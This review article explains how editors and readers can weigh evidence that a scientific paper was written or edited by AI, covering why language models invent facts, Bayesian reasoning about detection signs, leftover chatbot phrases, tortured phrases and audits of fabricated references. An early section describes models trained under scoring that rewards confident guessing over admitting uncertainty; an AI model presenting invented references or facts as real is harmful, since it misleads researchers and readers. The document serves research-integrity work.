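# Detecting AI-Written and AI-Edited Academic Papers from Their Errors and Style

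## What is being judged and how evidence is weighed

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can draft, translate and polish scientific papers, and some systems now produce whole papers with very little human work. Journal editors, peer reviewers, moderators of preprint servers (sites where researchers post papers ahead of peer review) and readers therefore have to judge manuscripts without knowing how they were produced. Most of the evidence is in the manuscript, such as a stray sentence from a chatbot, a reference to an article that was never published, a symbol that changes meaning halfway through a proof, or unusually frequent use of certain words. The strength of this evidence depends on what it is meant to show and how often people produce the same signs without AI.

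### Why fluent text can be false

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting it until it assigns high probability to similar text. The model writes by adding one word or piece of a word at a time, choosing among likely continuations. Its output is fluent because the training text was fluent, but it may not be accurate. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur millions of times, so models seldom get them wrong. A little-known scientist's birthday follows no pattern, and a model with almost no data on it can still produce a date that looks right but is wrong.

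Researchers call such confident falsehoods hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) showed mathematically that the first stage of training would lead to them even if the training text contained no errors. Their argument compares writing with an easier task, deciding whether a statement is valid. Any language model can be used for this task by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. A model that wrote almost no falsehoods could therefore also be used to judge validity accurately. Where the facts are arbitrary and accurate judgement is impossible, the model must write falsehoods too, at a rate at least roughly double its rate of misjudgement. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only this first stage should get at least 20% of birthdays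 wrong.

Later training reduces the problem but does not remove it. Kalai and colleagues blame much of it on the tests that developers use to compare models. A correct answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so guessing can only raise a model's score. When they asked three popular chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a plausible but wrong title. A bibliographic reference is the same sort of fact, since it matches an exact title with particular names, a year and page numbers. A model with web search can look these up, but the mathematical argument also applies to such models.

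### From proofreading to the fully automated paper

"Using AI" covers very different things. The STM Association's *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), from a trade body of academic publishers, lists nine uses. The mildest include correcting the language, translating an author's draft, tidying the presentation of data or code, and drawing an illustration. More substantial uses include plotting real results, suggesting references and drafting the text. The last is presenting machine-made content as though it were original data. In earlier guidelines, the association recommended banning this last use outright but saw no need for authors to disclose language correction.

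It is useful for readers to distinguish AI-edited text, which a person drafted and a language model then corrected, polished, translated or restructured, from AI-written text, whose wording came mostly from the model. *Project Rachel* (2025) makes a similar distinction between AI-assisted and AI-generated writing, based on whether human authors keep intellectual ownership throughout. The distinction is less clear in practice. Translation replaces every word but leaves the argument unchanged. Heavy rewriting may keep hardly any of the author's original paragraph, and the STM Association therefore classes significant rewriting with drafting.

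In a fully automated paper, the most extreme case, an AI system produces both the experiments and the text. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, The AI Scientist. It proposes ideas in a chosen area of machine learning and discards any that a literature search shows to be too close to existing work. It then writes and runs the experiment code, keeps notes on the results, and fills in a blank conference template section by section. To add citations, it queries a database of papers over 20 rounds and writes a short justification for each paper it might include. In the published trial, the team picked the most promising outputs at each stage, but nobody altered the manuscripts.

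Publishers and conferences have different rules on AI use. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026) point out in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS exempts editing help from any documentation in its 2026 rules, while ICLR, another machine-learning conference, asks authors to declare all use of a language model. They add that peer reviews can read alike whether a model corrected the English, expanded the reviewer's notes or wrote the entire review, although the rules treat these uses very differently. There is no obvious reason why papers should be easier to tell apart.

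### Machine-made papers before and after ChatGPT

Automatically generated papers are older than language models. In 2005, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released SCIgen, a program that generates nonsense computer science papers, partly as a joke and partly to expose conferences that accepted anything. The WMSCI 2005 conference accepted a SCIgen paper. The program uses a context-free grammar, a set of rules that replace each placeholder in a sentence with a phrase or more placeholders until only words are left. *Algorithmic Detection of Computer Generated Text* (2010) describes the output as random keywords in ready-made sentence structures, with random graphs and references added.

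Other people then submitted SCIgen's output as genuine research. *Automated scholarly paper review* (2021) reports that Labbé and Labbé had found 85 published examples by 2013. Such fraud was rare. *Tortured phrases* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2021) cites an estimate of 4.29 meaningless generated papers per million. It was also easy to expose, because anyone who knew the field could see that the text was meaningless by reading a page carefully, and a program could search for its fixed sentence structures.

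Paraphrasing tools such as QuillBot, which reword existing text, came next. Pellegrina and Helmy note in *AI for scientific integrity* that people were using QuillBot to disguise plagiarism before anyone had released a detector for machine-written text. Paraphrasers like these left behind "tortured phrases", garbled substitutes for standard technical terms. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, removed most of that clumsiness. It could write passable academic English on nearly any subject, and it had no fixed stock of sentences that a detector could search for.

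The systems of 2025 and 2026 go further because they are agents, meaning language models that can run code, search databases and act on the results over many steps. *Position* (2026), a paper about the strain on conferences, repeats an estimate that each paper from The AI Scientist costs about $15. The scale has also grown. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model and reported progress on 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

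### Three questions with separate answers

Someone who suspects a paper may be asking whether a language model wrote or edited the text, whether an author checked what the model produced, or whether the paper is sound, meaning that its methods, data and arguments support its conclusions. People easily confuse these questions, usually by assuming that a paper is worthless because a machine wrote it.

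The AI Scientist's papers show why a paper's quality should be judged separately from whether AI wrote it. Yamada and colleagues submitted three of them to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. One paper, reporting a negative result, scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the organisers said it would very probably have been accepted if the team had not withdrawn it as planned. This is modest evidence of quality, since the workshop accepted 70% of submissions and the team thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference. Still, reviewers found one fully automated paper respectable and turned down two others from the same system. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports worse results for other agents. Expert reviewers gave two agent-written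 papers a 2 and a 1 on a six-point scale, complaining of bizarre experiments and impenetrable prose.

OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts are a larger example of the same point. Retraction Watch reported that within a day of posting all 722, the company withdrew three because of errors. All of them came from the same model, so knowing who or what wrote them doesn't help identify the three with errors. A paper can also be nonsense without any machine involvement. The physicist Alan Sokal wrote a deliberately meaningless essay, which the cultural studies journal *Social Text* published in 1996.

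Whether anyone checked the text is another separate question. An invented reference is good evidence that checking failed, but it does not necessarily mean that nobody tried. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, described a near miss in an interview with the Chinese journalist Lin (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. Topaz had used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. Knowing that such tools invent things, he went through all the references and revised the piece several times. The journal's editor then queried one of the references, which the chatbot had added and which did not exist.

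A failure to check also doesn't settle whether the research is good. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references and found that the non-existent ones are mostly scattered thinly across papers that otherwise look legitimate. A biologist might run a careful experiment, ask a chatbot for background reading and paste in a reference that doesn't exist. The experiment would be just as good, though a reader would have reason to look harder at everything else.

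### What one sign is worth

Suppose a sign appears in 30% of AI-written papers and 3% of human-written ones (invented figures). The 30% is the sign's *true positive rate*, or recall, which is the share of AI-written papers it correctly flags. The 3% is its *false positive rate*, the share of human-written papers it wrongly flags. Dividing the first by the second gives a *likelihood ratio* of 10, meaning the sign appears 10 times as often in AI-written papers as in human-written ones.

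An editor with a flagged manuscript needs a different number, the *precision*, which is the share of flagged items that truly have the property being tested for. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) explains that doctors often mistake the true positive rate for the precision when they interpret a positive blood test. The true positive rate alone can't give the precision, which also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all papers in the pool that have the property.

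Bayes' rule connects these quantities, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of something are its probability divided by the probability of its opposite, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before seeing it × likelihood ratio

If 10% of the papers in a pool are AI-written, the odds before looking are 1/9. The sign multiplies them by 10, which gives 10/9, and odds of 10 to 9 are a probability of 10/19, or about 53%. If half the papers in the pool are AI-written, the odds start at 1, rise to 10, and end as a probability of 10/11, about 91%. Counting papers gives the same answers. In a pool of 10,000:

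| Base rate | AI-written papers with the sign | Human-written papers with the sign | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 of 100 | 297 of 9,900 | 9% |
| 10% | 300 of 1,000 | 270 of 9,000 | 53% |
| 50% | 1,500 of 5,000 | 150 of 5,000 | 91% |

The sign is the same in every row, but as the pool changes, a flag goes from probably a false alarm to probably correct. Since AI use differs considerably between fields and years, an editor in one discipline can't just borrow another's rule of thumb. A more accurate test helps less than one might hope. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) gives the example of a detector that catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 1% of the essays are AI-written, only about 16% of its flags are right.

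The absence of a sign is also evidence, though usually weak. In the example, 70% of AI-written papers and 97% of human-written ones lack the sign, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.72. At a base rate of 10%, a paper without the sign still has a 7% chance of being AI-written.

Schnell also warns against treating a detector's output as the result of this calculation. A figure such as "98% AI-generated" may be the share of sentences that look machine-made, or a raw score rescaled to look like a percentage. Even if the score is a probability, it assumes a base rate that the person reading it seldom knows.

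Each of these numbers applies only to a particular question. A glossy style might be ten times as common in AI-written papers as in human-written ones but equally common in sound and unsound papers. Its likelihood ratio for unsoundness would then be 1, so it would not be evidence either way about soundness. Base rates also depend on the question. Breaking a conference's rules on AI, for example, is much rarer than using AI. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia find that, at plausible rates of rule-breaking, even a strong detector used to catch rule-breakers flags more people who complied than people who did not.

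Researchers can estimate a test's false positive rate by running it on papers from before ChatGPT, which are nearly all human-written, and counting how many it flags. *Style as a Confound* (2026) did this with papers from 2018 to 2022 and reports rates from under 1% to nearly 100%, depending on the detector. True positive rates are harder to measure because they require papers known to be AI-written, which researchers usually have to generate themselves. Rates measured on one group of papers may not hold for another.

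### Why several signs do not simply multiply

The likelihood ratios of two signs can be multiplied only if the signs are independent within each group, human-written and AI-written. Among human-written papers, for example, those with the first sign must be no more likely than the rest to have the second. If the signs are independent in this way and each has a likelihood ratio of 10, their joint ratio is 100, and at a base rate of 10% a paper with both has a 92% chance of being AI-written.

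Haste alone can break that condition. Suppose that one human author in ten is in a hurry, that each sign appears in 30% of the hurried papers, and that neither appears in the careful ones. Each sign then appears in 3% of human papers overall, as before. Among 9,000 human papers, 900 are hurried, 270 of those show the first sign, and 81 show both. Among 1,000 AI-written papers, if the signs do occur independently there, 300 show the first and 90 show both. So 90 of the 171 papers with both signs are AI-written, or 53%, the same as for one sign alone. The second sign adds no evidence because a human paper with the first sign must have been written in a hurry, and hurried authors produce the second sign as often as the AI does.

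The correct multiplier for a second sign is how many times more often it appears in AI-written papers than in human-written ones, counting only papers that already show the first sign. Hardly anyone has measured this in academic papers. Some evidence suggests that faults cluster, however. Zhao and colleagues found non-existent references especially among small teams and authors with few earlier publications, and manuscripts that moderators of the preprint server arXiv rejected contained them at 4.5 times the rate of accepted ones.

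Like haste, weak English can set off several tests of style at once, because an author writing in a second language may rely on stock phrases and a narrow vocabulary. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written English essays by non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays on average, and all seven flagged the same 18. If their errors had been independent, they should have all agreed on about three essays at most. Those 18 essays had unusually predictable wording, so the seven verdicts against each student were largely one observation about vocabulary.

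Two detectors' errors are sometimes independent, and this can be tested. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compares two detectors on 1.77 million human-written web pages. If their errors were unrelated, both would be expected to flag 5,422 of the same pages by chance, which is very close to the actual overlap of 5,278. On pages that involved AI, however, the two tended to miss the same ones. The study excluded a third detector because it came from the same developer as one of the first two and failed the independence test on AI-involved text, so including it would have counted the same evidence twice.

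*Use of prior odds for missing persons identifications* describes how this problem arose in a California robbery case that reached appeal in 1968. The prosecutor multiplied together the frequencies of a couple's characteristics, treating a beard and a moustache as unrelated, and arrived at odds of 1 in 12 million. The appeal court overturned the conviction, partly because nobody had justified assuming independence. *Honey authenticity*, a paper on forensic reports about food fraud, suggests the cautious approach of counting only one finding when several are probably correlated. This gives exactly the right answer in the example of the hurried authors.

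## Chatbot text and garbled phrases left in a paper

The clearest sign of AI use in a paper is text that a chatbot addressed to its user. It ends up there when an author pastes a chatbot's answer into the manuscript without removing the remarks around it. HKUST Library's *Papers with Evidence of AI Writing* gives typical examples from published papers, including "As an AI language model, I…", "Certainly! Here is…" and a mention of a "knowledge cutoff in September 2021", the date when an early ChatGPT model's training text ended. Another common example is "Regenerate response", the label of a button that appeared with ChatGPT's answers. Some papers contain a chatbot's offer to revise a summary or its instruction to fill in the real numbers.

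Hardly any author would put chatbot text or garbled phrases in a paper on purpose, and anyone with a search engine can look for them. The news site 404 Media searched Google Scholar for "As of my last knowledge update" and found 115 articles, according to Popular Science's *AI-generated nonsense is leaking into scientific journals*. Someone then has to read each result, because a paper may be quoting the phrase.

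### Who collects the cases

Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, developed a search strategy for these phrases and posts what he finds on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers. Retraction Watch's public list, *Papers and peer reviews with evidence of ChatGPT writing*, is based on his strategy. In May 2026 it had 92 entries for papers, plus two peer reviews and one author's reply to reviewers. The 92 paper entries cover slightly fewer separate works, because one paper appears twice and two others seem to be listed as both a preprint and a published version. The entries include articles in *PLOS ONE* and *Inorganic Chemistry*, a doctoral thesis and an encyclopedia chapter. Only four carry a note that the publisher or host retracted or removed the work.

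Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville runs a larger collection, Academ-AI, which documents suspected undeclared AI use. Its first 768 cases included examples from journals, conference proceedings and textbooks from respected publishers, who had corrected very few of them. The most recent count, 1,054 cases, is probably also Academ-AI's, but it comes from a single article, *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), which attributes the database to Cabanac. The article's description matches Academ-AI, which *New Study* (2025), a reposted news report, correctly credits to Glynn.

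### Tortured phrases

Tortured phrases mostly come from older paraphrasing tools rather than chatbots. These tools swap words for synonyms even inside fixed terms. "Breast cancer" becomes "bosom peril", "artificial neural network" becomes "fake neural organization", and "glucose intolerance" becomes "glucose bigotry". Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov coined the term "tortured phrases" in 2021, after finding them mainly in computer science and especially in the journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems*.

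Cabanac's Problematic Paper Screener automatically searches for known tortured phrases by sending them as queries to Dimensions, a database of scientific publications, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. A query can match three words within a five-word window, which also catches versions with another word in between. Users suggest new phrases, and the administrators add those likely to produce few false positives. People judge whether each flagged paper is problematic or genuine.

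The list of tortured phrases has grown quickly. *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment* (2022) describes a version of the tool with 276 phrases, which had found 1,694 papers. By early 2025, the list had 6,545 phrases and the tool had flagged 18,582 documents, according to *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025). Publishers can search incoming manuscripts for the same phrases. In The Conversation's *Problematic Paper Screener*, Cabanac and Labbé say the tool contributed to more than 1,000 retractions.

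The Problematic Paper Screener's *'Tortured Phrases' Detector* lists a paper only if it matches at least five garbled phrases, or one that is unmistakable, such as "sign to clamor" for "signal to noise". The listed papers are 3% of all papers with any match, so if the list is still close to its 2025 size, roughly 600,000 papers contain at least one of the phrases. Many of those matches may be innocent, and the threshold keeps papers with only a few of them off the list.

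Tortured phrases are poor evidence that ChatGPT or a similar model wrote a paper. *Year after year* (2024) found 75 papers with at least five tortured phrases in one conference series that had been running since 2016, well before ChatGPT. Language models also tend to use the standard term, such as "breast cancer" rather than "bosom peril", because it is by far the most common wording in their training text. If anything, a tortured phrase is slight evidence that a passage did not come straight from a modern chatbot, though an author could still put a chatbot's answer through a paraphraser to hide where it came from.

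Weak English is not a good explanation either. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025), whose title includes a garbled version of "random forest", rejects the idea that tortured phrases come from non-native English speakers. Its rejection is plausible, since people who write in a second language usually learn their field's technical terms from its papers.

### The history of "vegetative electron microscopy"

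The nonsense term "vegetative electron microscopy" has a particularly well-documented history. It resembles the name of a standard laboratory technique, scanning electron microscopy. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the term to two unrelated errors. When someone digitised two papers from the 1950s, the software read across the gap between columns and joined "vegetative" to "electron". Decades later, the term appeared in English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019. The likely cause was mistranslation, because the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

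Retraction Watch (2025) reports that a Russian chemist using a pseudonym pointed out the term on PubPeer in November 2022. The term appeared in a paper about breaking down ibuprofen in wastewater, and that paper matched a Farsi advertisement on the messaging app Telegram offering authorship for sale. Magazinov then searched for the term and found more papers, most with authors from Iran. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22.

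Publishers responded differently. Springer Nature retracted the ibuprofen paper, citing compromised peer review among other problems. MDPI corrected another paper to read "scanning electron microscopy", which fits the mistranslation theory. Elsevier first defended the term as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the sample was bacterial cellulose. It later issued a correction.

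Language models have learned the term too. Snoswell and colleagues gave several models snippets of the original papers to continue. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently supplied "vegetative electron microscopy", but the earlier GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The team thinks the models most likely picked it up from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages used in training.

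This experiment shows that the models can reproduce the term when the surrounding text prompts it, but not how often they would use it when an author asks for help describing a microscope image. GPT-3 came out in 2020, so it cannot have written the papers from 2017 and 2019. A later author could have got the term from a chatbot, from the same mistranslation or by copying an earlier paper, and the term alone isn't enough to tell which. The author may not even have written it, since readers of Retraction Watch's article found a 2020 paper with the term in the abstract on the journal's website but not in the PDF.

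### What a copied error reveals

When the same odd mistake turns up in many papers, they probably have a common source. James Heathers, who investigates errors in medical research, found the same few mistakes in about 200 papers, according to Rock-Torcivia. One was "Kolmogorovor information complexity", which garbles the name of the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. Heathers suspects that the papers are variants of a single paper sold by a paper mill, a business that produces fake research for paying authors. That would be strong evidence of fraud, but not of AI writing, because a paper mill can make variants without a language model.

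Innocent mistakes can spread in a similar way. In *Why do people keep writing about the imaginary compound Cr2Gr2Te6?*, Shirriff (2025) discusses a misspelling of Cr2Ge2Te6, a real compound of chromium, germanium and tellurium. No element has the symbol Gr. One typing error would be enough to start the spread if later writers copied the formula without checking it.

Sometimes the common source is the language model itself. Maiberg (2026), in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, describes research on names that chatbots repeatedly give to invented people, such as Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. The researchers found 1,655 records with such authors on Zenodo, a repository where anyone with a free account can post work. The records listed journals that do not exist and false publication dates. These details help identify the fakes, because real people can also be called Marcus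 Chen. Some names are more common in the output of particular models, so they may indicate which model wrote a text. One of the researchers warned that this may not last, because the names are now spreading across the web and into the training text of other models.

### False alarms

Papers about chatbots naturally contain the phrases these searches look for. The abstract of *Almost Nobody Is Using ChatGPT to Write Academic Science Papers (Yet)* (Desaire, Isom and Hua, 2024) quotes "regenerate response" as an example of an obvious sign of chatbot use. *The Utility of AI in Writing a Scientific Review Article* criticizes ChatGPT's "knowledge cutoff date of September 2021". Its authors had used the chatbot openly, as an experiment, and they mention the date because they had checked its work. Papers about tortured phrases have the same problem. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"*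 predicts that Cabanac's screener will flag it, and relies on the human check to clear it.

Quoted chatbot transcripts are harder to recognise when the search result shows only one line. For example, a study of how well chatbots answer patients' questions might print the answers in full, including "As an AI language model". Instructions to fill in a number are even more ambiguous, because they could come from a chatbot, a journal's template or a co-author's note in an early draft. A sentence in which the writer claims to be an AI is much stronger evidence, unless it is a quotation.

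Translation can also produce nonsense that looks like a tortured phrase. A reader of Retraction Watch's article gave the example of a Chinese slogan about cultivating morality and educating people, which machine translation sometimes renders as "Khalid ents". The software treats the first two characters as the name Khalid and translates the other two literally as "tree people". An author who cannot read English well may be unable to notice the error, and the original argument could still be entirely their own.

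### What a confirmed hit proves

Once a reader has ruled out these explanations, leftover chatbot text shows that someone used a chatbot on that passage and that nobody read the result properly. If the paper was peer-reviewed, the reviewers and editors missed it too.

Leftover chatbot text does not show that the chatbot wrote the whole paper. ChatGPT showed the "Regenerate response" button whether it had written a new paragraph or only corrected the grammar of an old one. An instruction to insert the real numbers is more worrying, because it suggests that the chatbot drafted a passage about results without having any results. The authors may have had real results and forgotten to add them. Asking to see the data is a better way to check this than arguing over the wording.

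Cabanac noticed the phrase "Regenerate Response" in a paper in the physics journal *Physica Scripta*, and the authors then admitted that they had used ChatGPT to help draft it. The publisher retracted the paper because they had not declared this, Futurism reported. The retraction therefore does not show whether the paper's mathematics was right.

Leftover chatbot text in one section is weak evidence about how the others were written. Co-authors often divide up the writing, so whoever pasted a chatbot's answer into the introduction may have had nothing to do with the experiments. The text doesn't identify that person. Leftover text is still a good reason to check the rest of the paper more carefully, since authors who left one passage unread may have left others unread too.

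### Why these searches find few papers

An author can find and delete leftover chatbot text by reading the paper once. Searches for such text therefore catch the most careless users, who may be a small and unusual minority. Cabanac's screener searches about 130 million publications, but by early 2025 it had found just over 70 papers with obvious ChatGPT phrases, according to an article reprinted by Brewminate.

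Desaire and colleagues give some idea of how many cases such searches miss. They used a program that detects AI text by its style to check 19,000 introductions published in 2023 and early 2024 in ten journals from one publisher, and estimated that authors had used ChatGPT to write or significantly edit 1–3% of them, even where no obvious phrases remained. That would be 190 to 570 papers, more than Retraction Watch's list contains for all journals. An estimate this low could be badly off if the program wrongly flagged even 1% of human-written introductions. AI use has since grown, and Rock-Torcivia cites an analysis that found signs of it in up to 22% of computer science papers.

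Authors rarely disclose that they used AI. Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* reports on a study in which Yongyuan He and Yi Bu of Peking University examined more than a million papers. They found that the share of papers disclosing AI use rose from about 0.1% in 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025, far below the share that appeared to have used it.

Finding no leftover chatbot text in a paper barely lowers the probability that it is AI-written. Suppose that 10% of papers are AI-written and that one in a hundred of those contains an obvious chatbot phrase, while human-written papers never do. Finding no such phrase then lowers the probability from 10% to 9.9%.

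These traces are also likely to become rarer. A phrase such as "regenerate response" stops appearing in new papers once the company changes its button. ArXiv's one-year bans for AI-generated work, which Maiberg mentions, give authors another reason to reread what they paste. Fully automated systems such as The AI Scientist, which writes directly into a conference template, can avoid copying from a chat window, so they don't pick up stray button labels.

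## Fabricated references and how common they are

A fabricated reference is a citation to a work that does not exist. It is harder to notice than a stray chatbot sentence because it may look normal, but anyone can check it against a database of publications. Researchers can therefore count fabricated references across millions of papers, which they can do for few other signs of unchecked output. Their estimates for the same conference or archive differ by factors of five to twenty, largely because they used different methods.

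### Why language models invent references

A model that cites papers without looking them up can usually reproduce a famous paper's title, authors and year, because they appear together in thousands of reference lists. For an obscure paper, it may have learned little more than how titles in the field sound and which surnames are common there, so it has to guess the details.

Experiments fit this explanation. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, cites a study in which GPT-4o invented 28–29% of its references on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder, but only 6% on major depression. Naser also asked ten models for references in four fields. All ten did worse when asked for recent work than for classic work, which has had longer to accumulate citations. The share of references that failed Naser's check ranged from 11.4% to 56.8% across the models. These figures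 overstate how much the models invented, because the check counted close matches as failures, and 71 of 75 sampled close matches were real.

Invented references also tend to name prominent scientists. Zhao and colleagues found that real scientists named in non-existent references in arXiv papers had on average 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references.

Systems that search a database can avoid most fabricated references because the model does not have to write the reference itself. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, by the librarian Aaron Tay, describes how these systems retrieve passages from the database, each with its own ID code, and the model cites only the code. An ordinary program then rejects any code that does not belong to a retrieved passage and replaces the others with full references.

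A model that types out a reference itself can get the details wrong even after a search. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) informally tried to make ChatGPT 5 fabricate a reference outright and never succeeded. But the references it gave consistently had extra words, wrong authors and invalid DOIs, the permanent codes that identify publications online.

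Better tools have not yet reduced the number of fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues found that non-existent references kept increasing through 2025, and suggest that new search and research assistants may have contributed by supplying references automatically. More authors also now use chatbots, which could outweigh a lower error rate per reference. Bienz and colleagues found nearly 17,000 articles on Google Scholar containing links that end in "utm_source=chatgpt.com", a tag that strongly suggests the link came from ChatGPT. The linked works may well be real, so the tag is not a sign of fabrication.

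### Five kinds of faulty reference

A *non-existent work* is a cited work whose title, authors and publication details match no real publication. *GhostCite* (2026) gives the example of a NeurIPS 2025 paper that cites an article on watermarking source code by "Alex Brown and James Wilson". The article appears in none of the major databases.

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) defines a *chimeric reference* as a fabricated reference whose elements are each plausible and partly real but together describe a publication that does not exist.

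A *real work with wrong authors* is easier to trace because readers can still find it by its title. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues list a reference to a paper on making language models faster. The title, conference and year are right, but only one surname in the author list is correct.

A *wrong identifier* is a DOI, arXiv number or link that leads to a different work. On its own, it is weak evidence of fabrication. In 50 survey papers about language models, İlter found 41 real works with faulty identifiers and 13 fabricated references. A correct identifier doesn't prove that a reference is right, either. One of the 13 fabricated references had the correct arXiv number for the Self-Refine paper, but an invented author list and a title with "with GPT-4" added. Anyone who clicked the link would have seen a real paper on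 the expected subject.

The last fault is citing a *real work that does not support the claim*. A database search can't detect this. As Tay points out, confirming that a paper exists does not show that it supports the sentence citing it, so someone has to read the paper. Zhao and colleagues consider this fault more common than citing non-existent works, but none of the audits described below counts it.

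It is unclear which kind of fabrication is most common. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classed 66 of 100 fabricated references from NeurIPS papers as invented outright and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. But İlter classed nine of the 13 fabrications in the survey papers as mixtures. This may be partly because İlter searched publishers' pages and the web for real works that a doubtful reference might have distorted, while Ansari worked from short notes on each reference.

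### A chimeric reference taken apart

One of İlter's chimeric references is "ContrastiveMix: Overcoming Code-mixing Dilemmas in Multilingual Spoken Language Understanding". ContrastiveMix is a real method, but the paper that introduced it is about something else.

| Part of the reference | As cited | The real paper |
|---|---|---|
| Method | ContrastiveMix | ContrastiveMix |
| Subject | Understanding speech in several languages | Searching for information across languages |
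| Authors | Lin, Chen and Liu | Do, Lee and Hwang |
| Conference | NAACL 2024 | NAACL 2024 |
| Type of paper | Long | Short |

A reader who searched for the method's name would find a real paper from the right conference and year, and might stop there. İlter notes that the identifier also has the correct form for that conference. The reader would find the problem only by comparing the authors or the full title.

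This fault is more harmful than a wrong author list because it also misrepresents the research. Someone relying on the survey would think that researchers had applied ContrastiveMix to speech, when the real paper is about information retrieval.

### Audits of biomedical papers and preprints

Maxim Topaz, the Columbia researcher whose chatbot had added a non-existent reference to his commentary, later led a large audit that *The Lancet* published in May 2026. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), his team examined 2,471,758 papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. The papers contained 125.6 million references, of which 97.1 million had a PubMed identifier, which links to a record in the main index of biomedical literature.

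CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a program that compared each reference with the record its identifier led to, filtered out mismatches that were probably harmless, and searched four databases for the remaining titles. The program counted a reference as fabricated if none of the databases had its title.

The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers affected rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 two years later. For early 2026, up to the seventh week, it was one in 277. Most of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, but in one article on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated, and all 18 listed real urologists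 as authors.

These numbers are probably too low. An invented work has no PubMed identifier, so the program could catch it only if the reference carried another work's identifier. The program did not check the 28.5 million references without identifiers, which may include many fabricated ones. The team estimated that 91% of the flagged references were fabricated, but did not measure how many fabricated references the program missed.

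Zhao and colleagues estimated how many references were fabricated without judging each one. They looked up the titles of 111 million references from PubMed Central and three preprint servers: arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law). Some real works fail such a search because a database lacks them or software misreads the title. The share that failed was fairly steady until late 2022, so the team treated that share as the normal level of error and counted only the later excess as fabricated.

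By August 2025, that excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. The team's total of 146,932 for 2025 assumes the trend continued to the end of the year. Almost two-thirds of the August count came from PubMed Central, where the team examined a 10% sample of papers. The method can't identify which references are fabricated, and anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022 would inflate the estimate. However, the excess was larger in papers and fields with more signs of AI writing, which supports the team's interpretation.

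Both audits include papers from PubMed Central, but their results there differ widely. Topaz's team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is roughly 0.013% of references, about a twentieth of the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues found. The missing identifiers probably explain much of the gap, but nobody has tested this by running both methods on the same papers.

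### Audits of computer science conferences

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all 17,842 papers from three computational linguistics conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. Their software picked out references that mentioned arXiv or one of these conferences but had no closely matching title in the databases it searched. This left 2,950 papers, which they checked by hand. They counted a reference as fabricated if they could not find the work, or if they found a similar one but the reference got at least two important details wrong.

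The team confirmed fabricated references in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). The share was 3.7% at EMNLP 2025, the latest of the conferences. They stopped checking a paper after finding one fabricated reference, so they counted affected papers rather than fabricated references. They describe their count as a minimum because the software considered only some of the references.

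Shmatko and colleagues at GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and checking references, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. They published a list of 100 references that a person had confirmed were fabricated. These references appear in 53 papers by one count on their page and 51 by another, or about 1.1% of those scanned.

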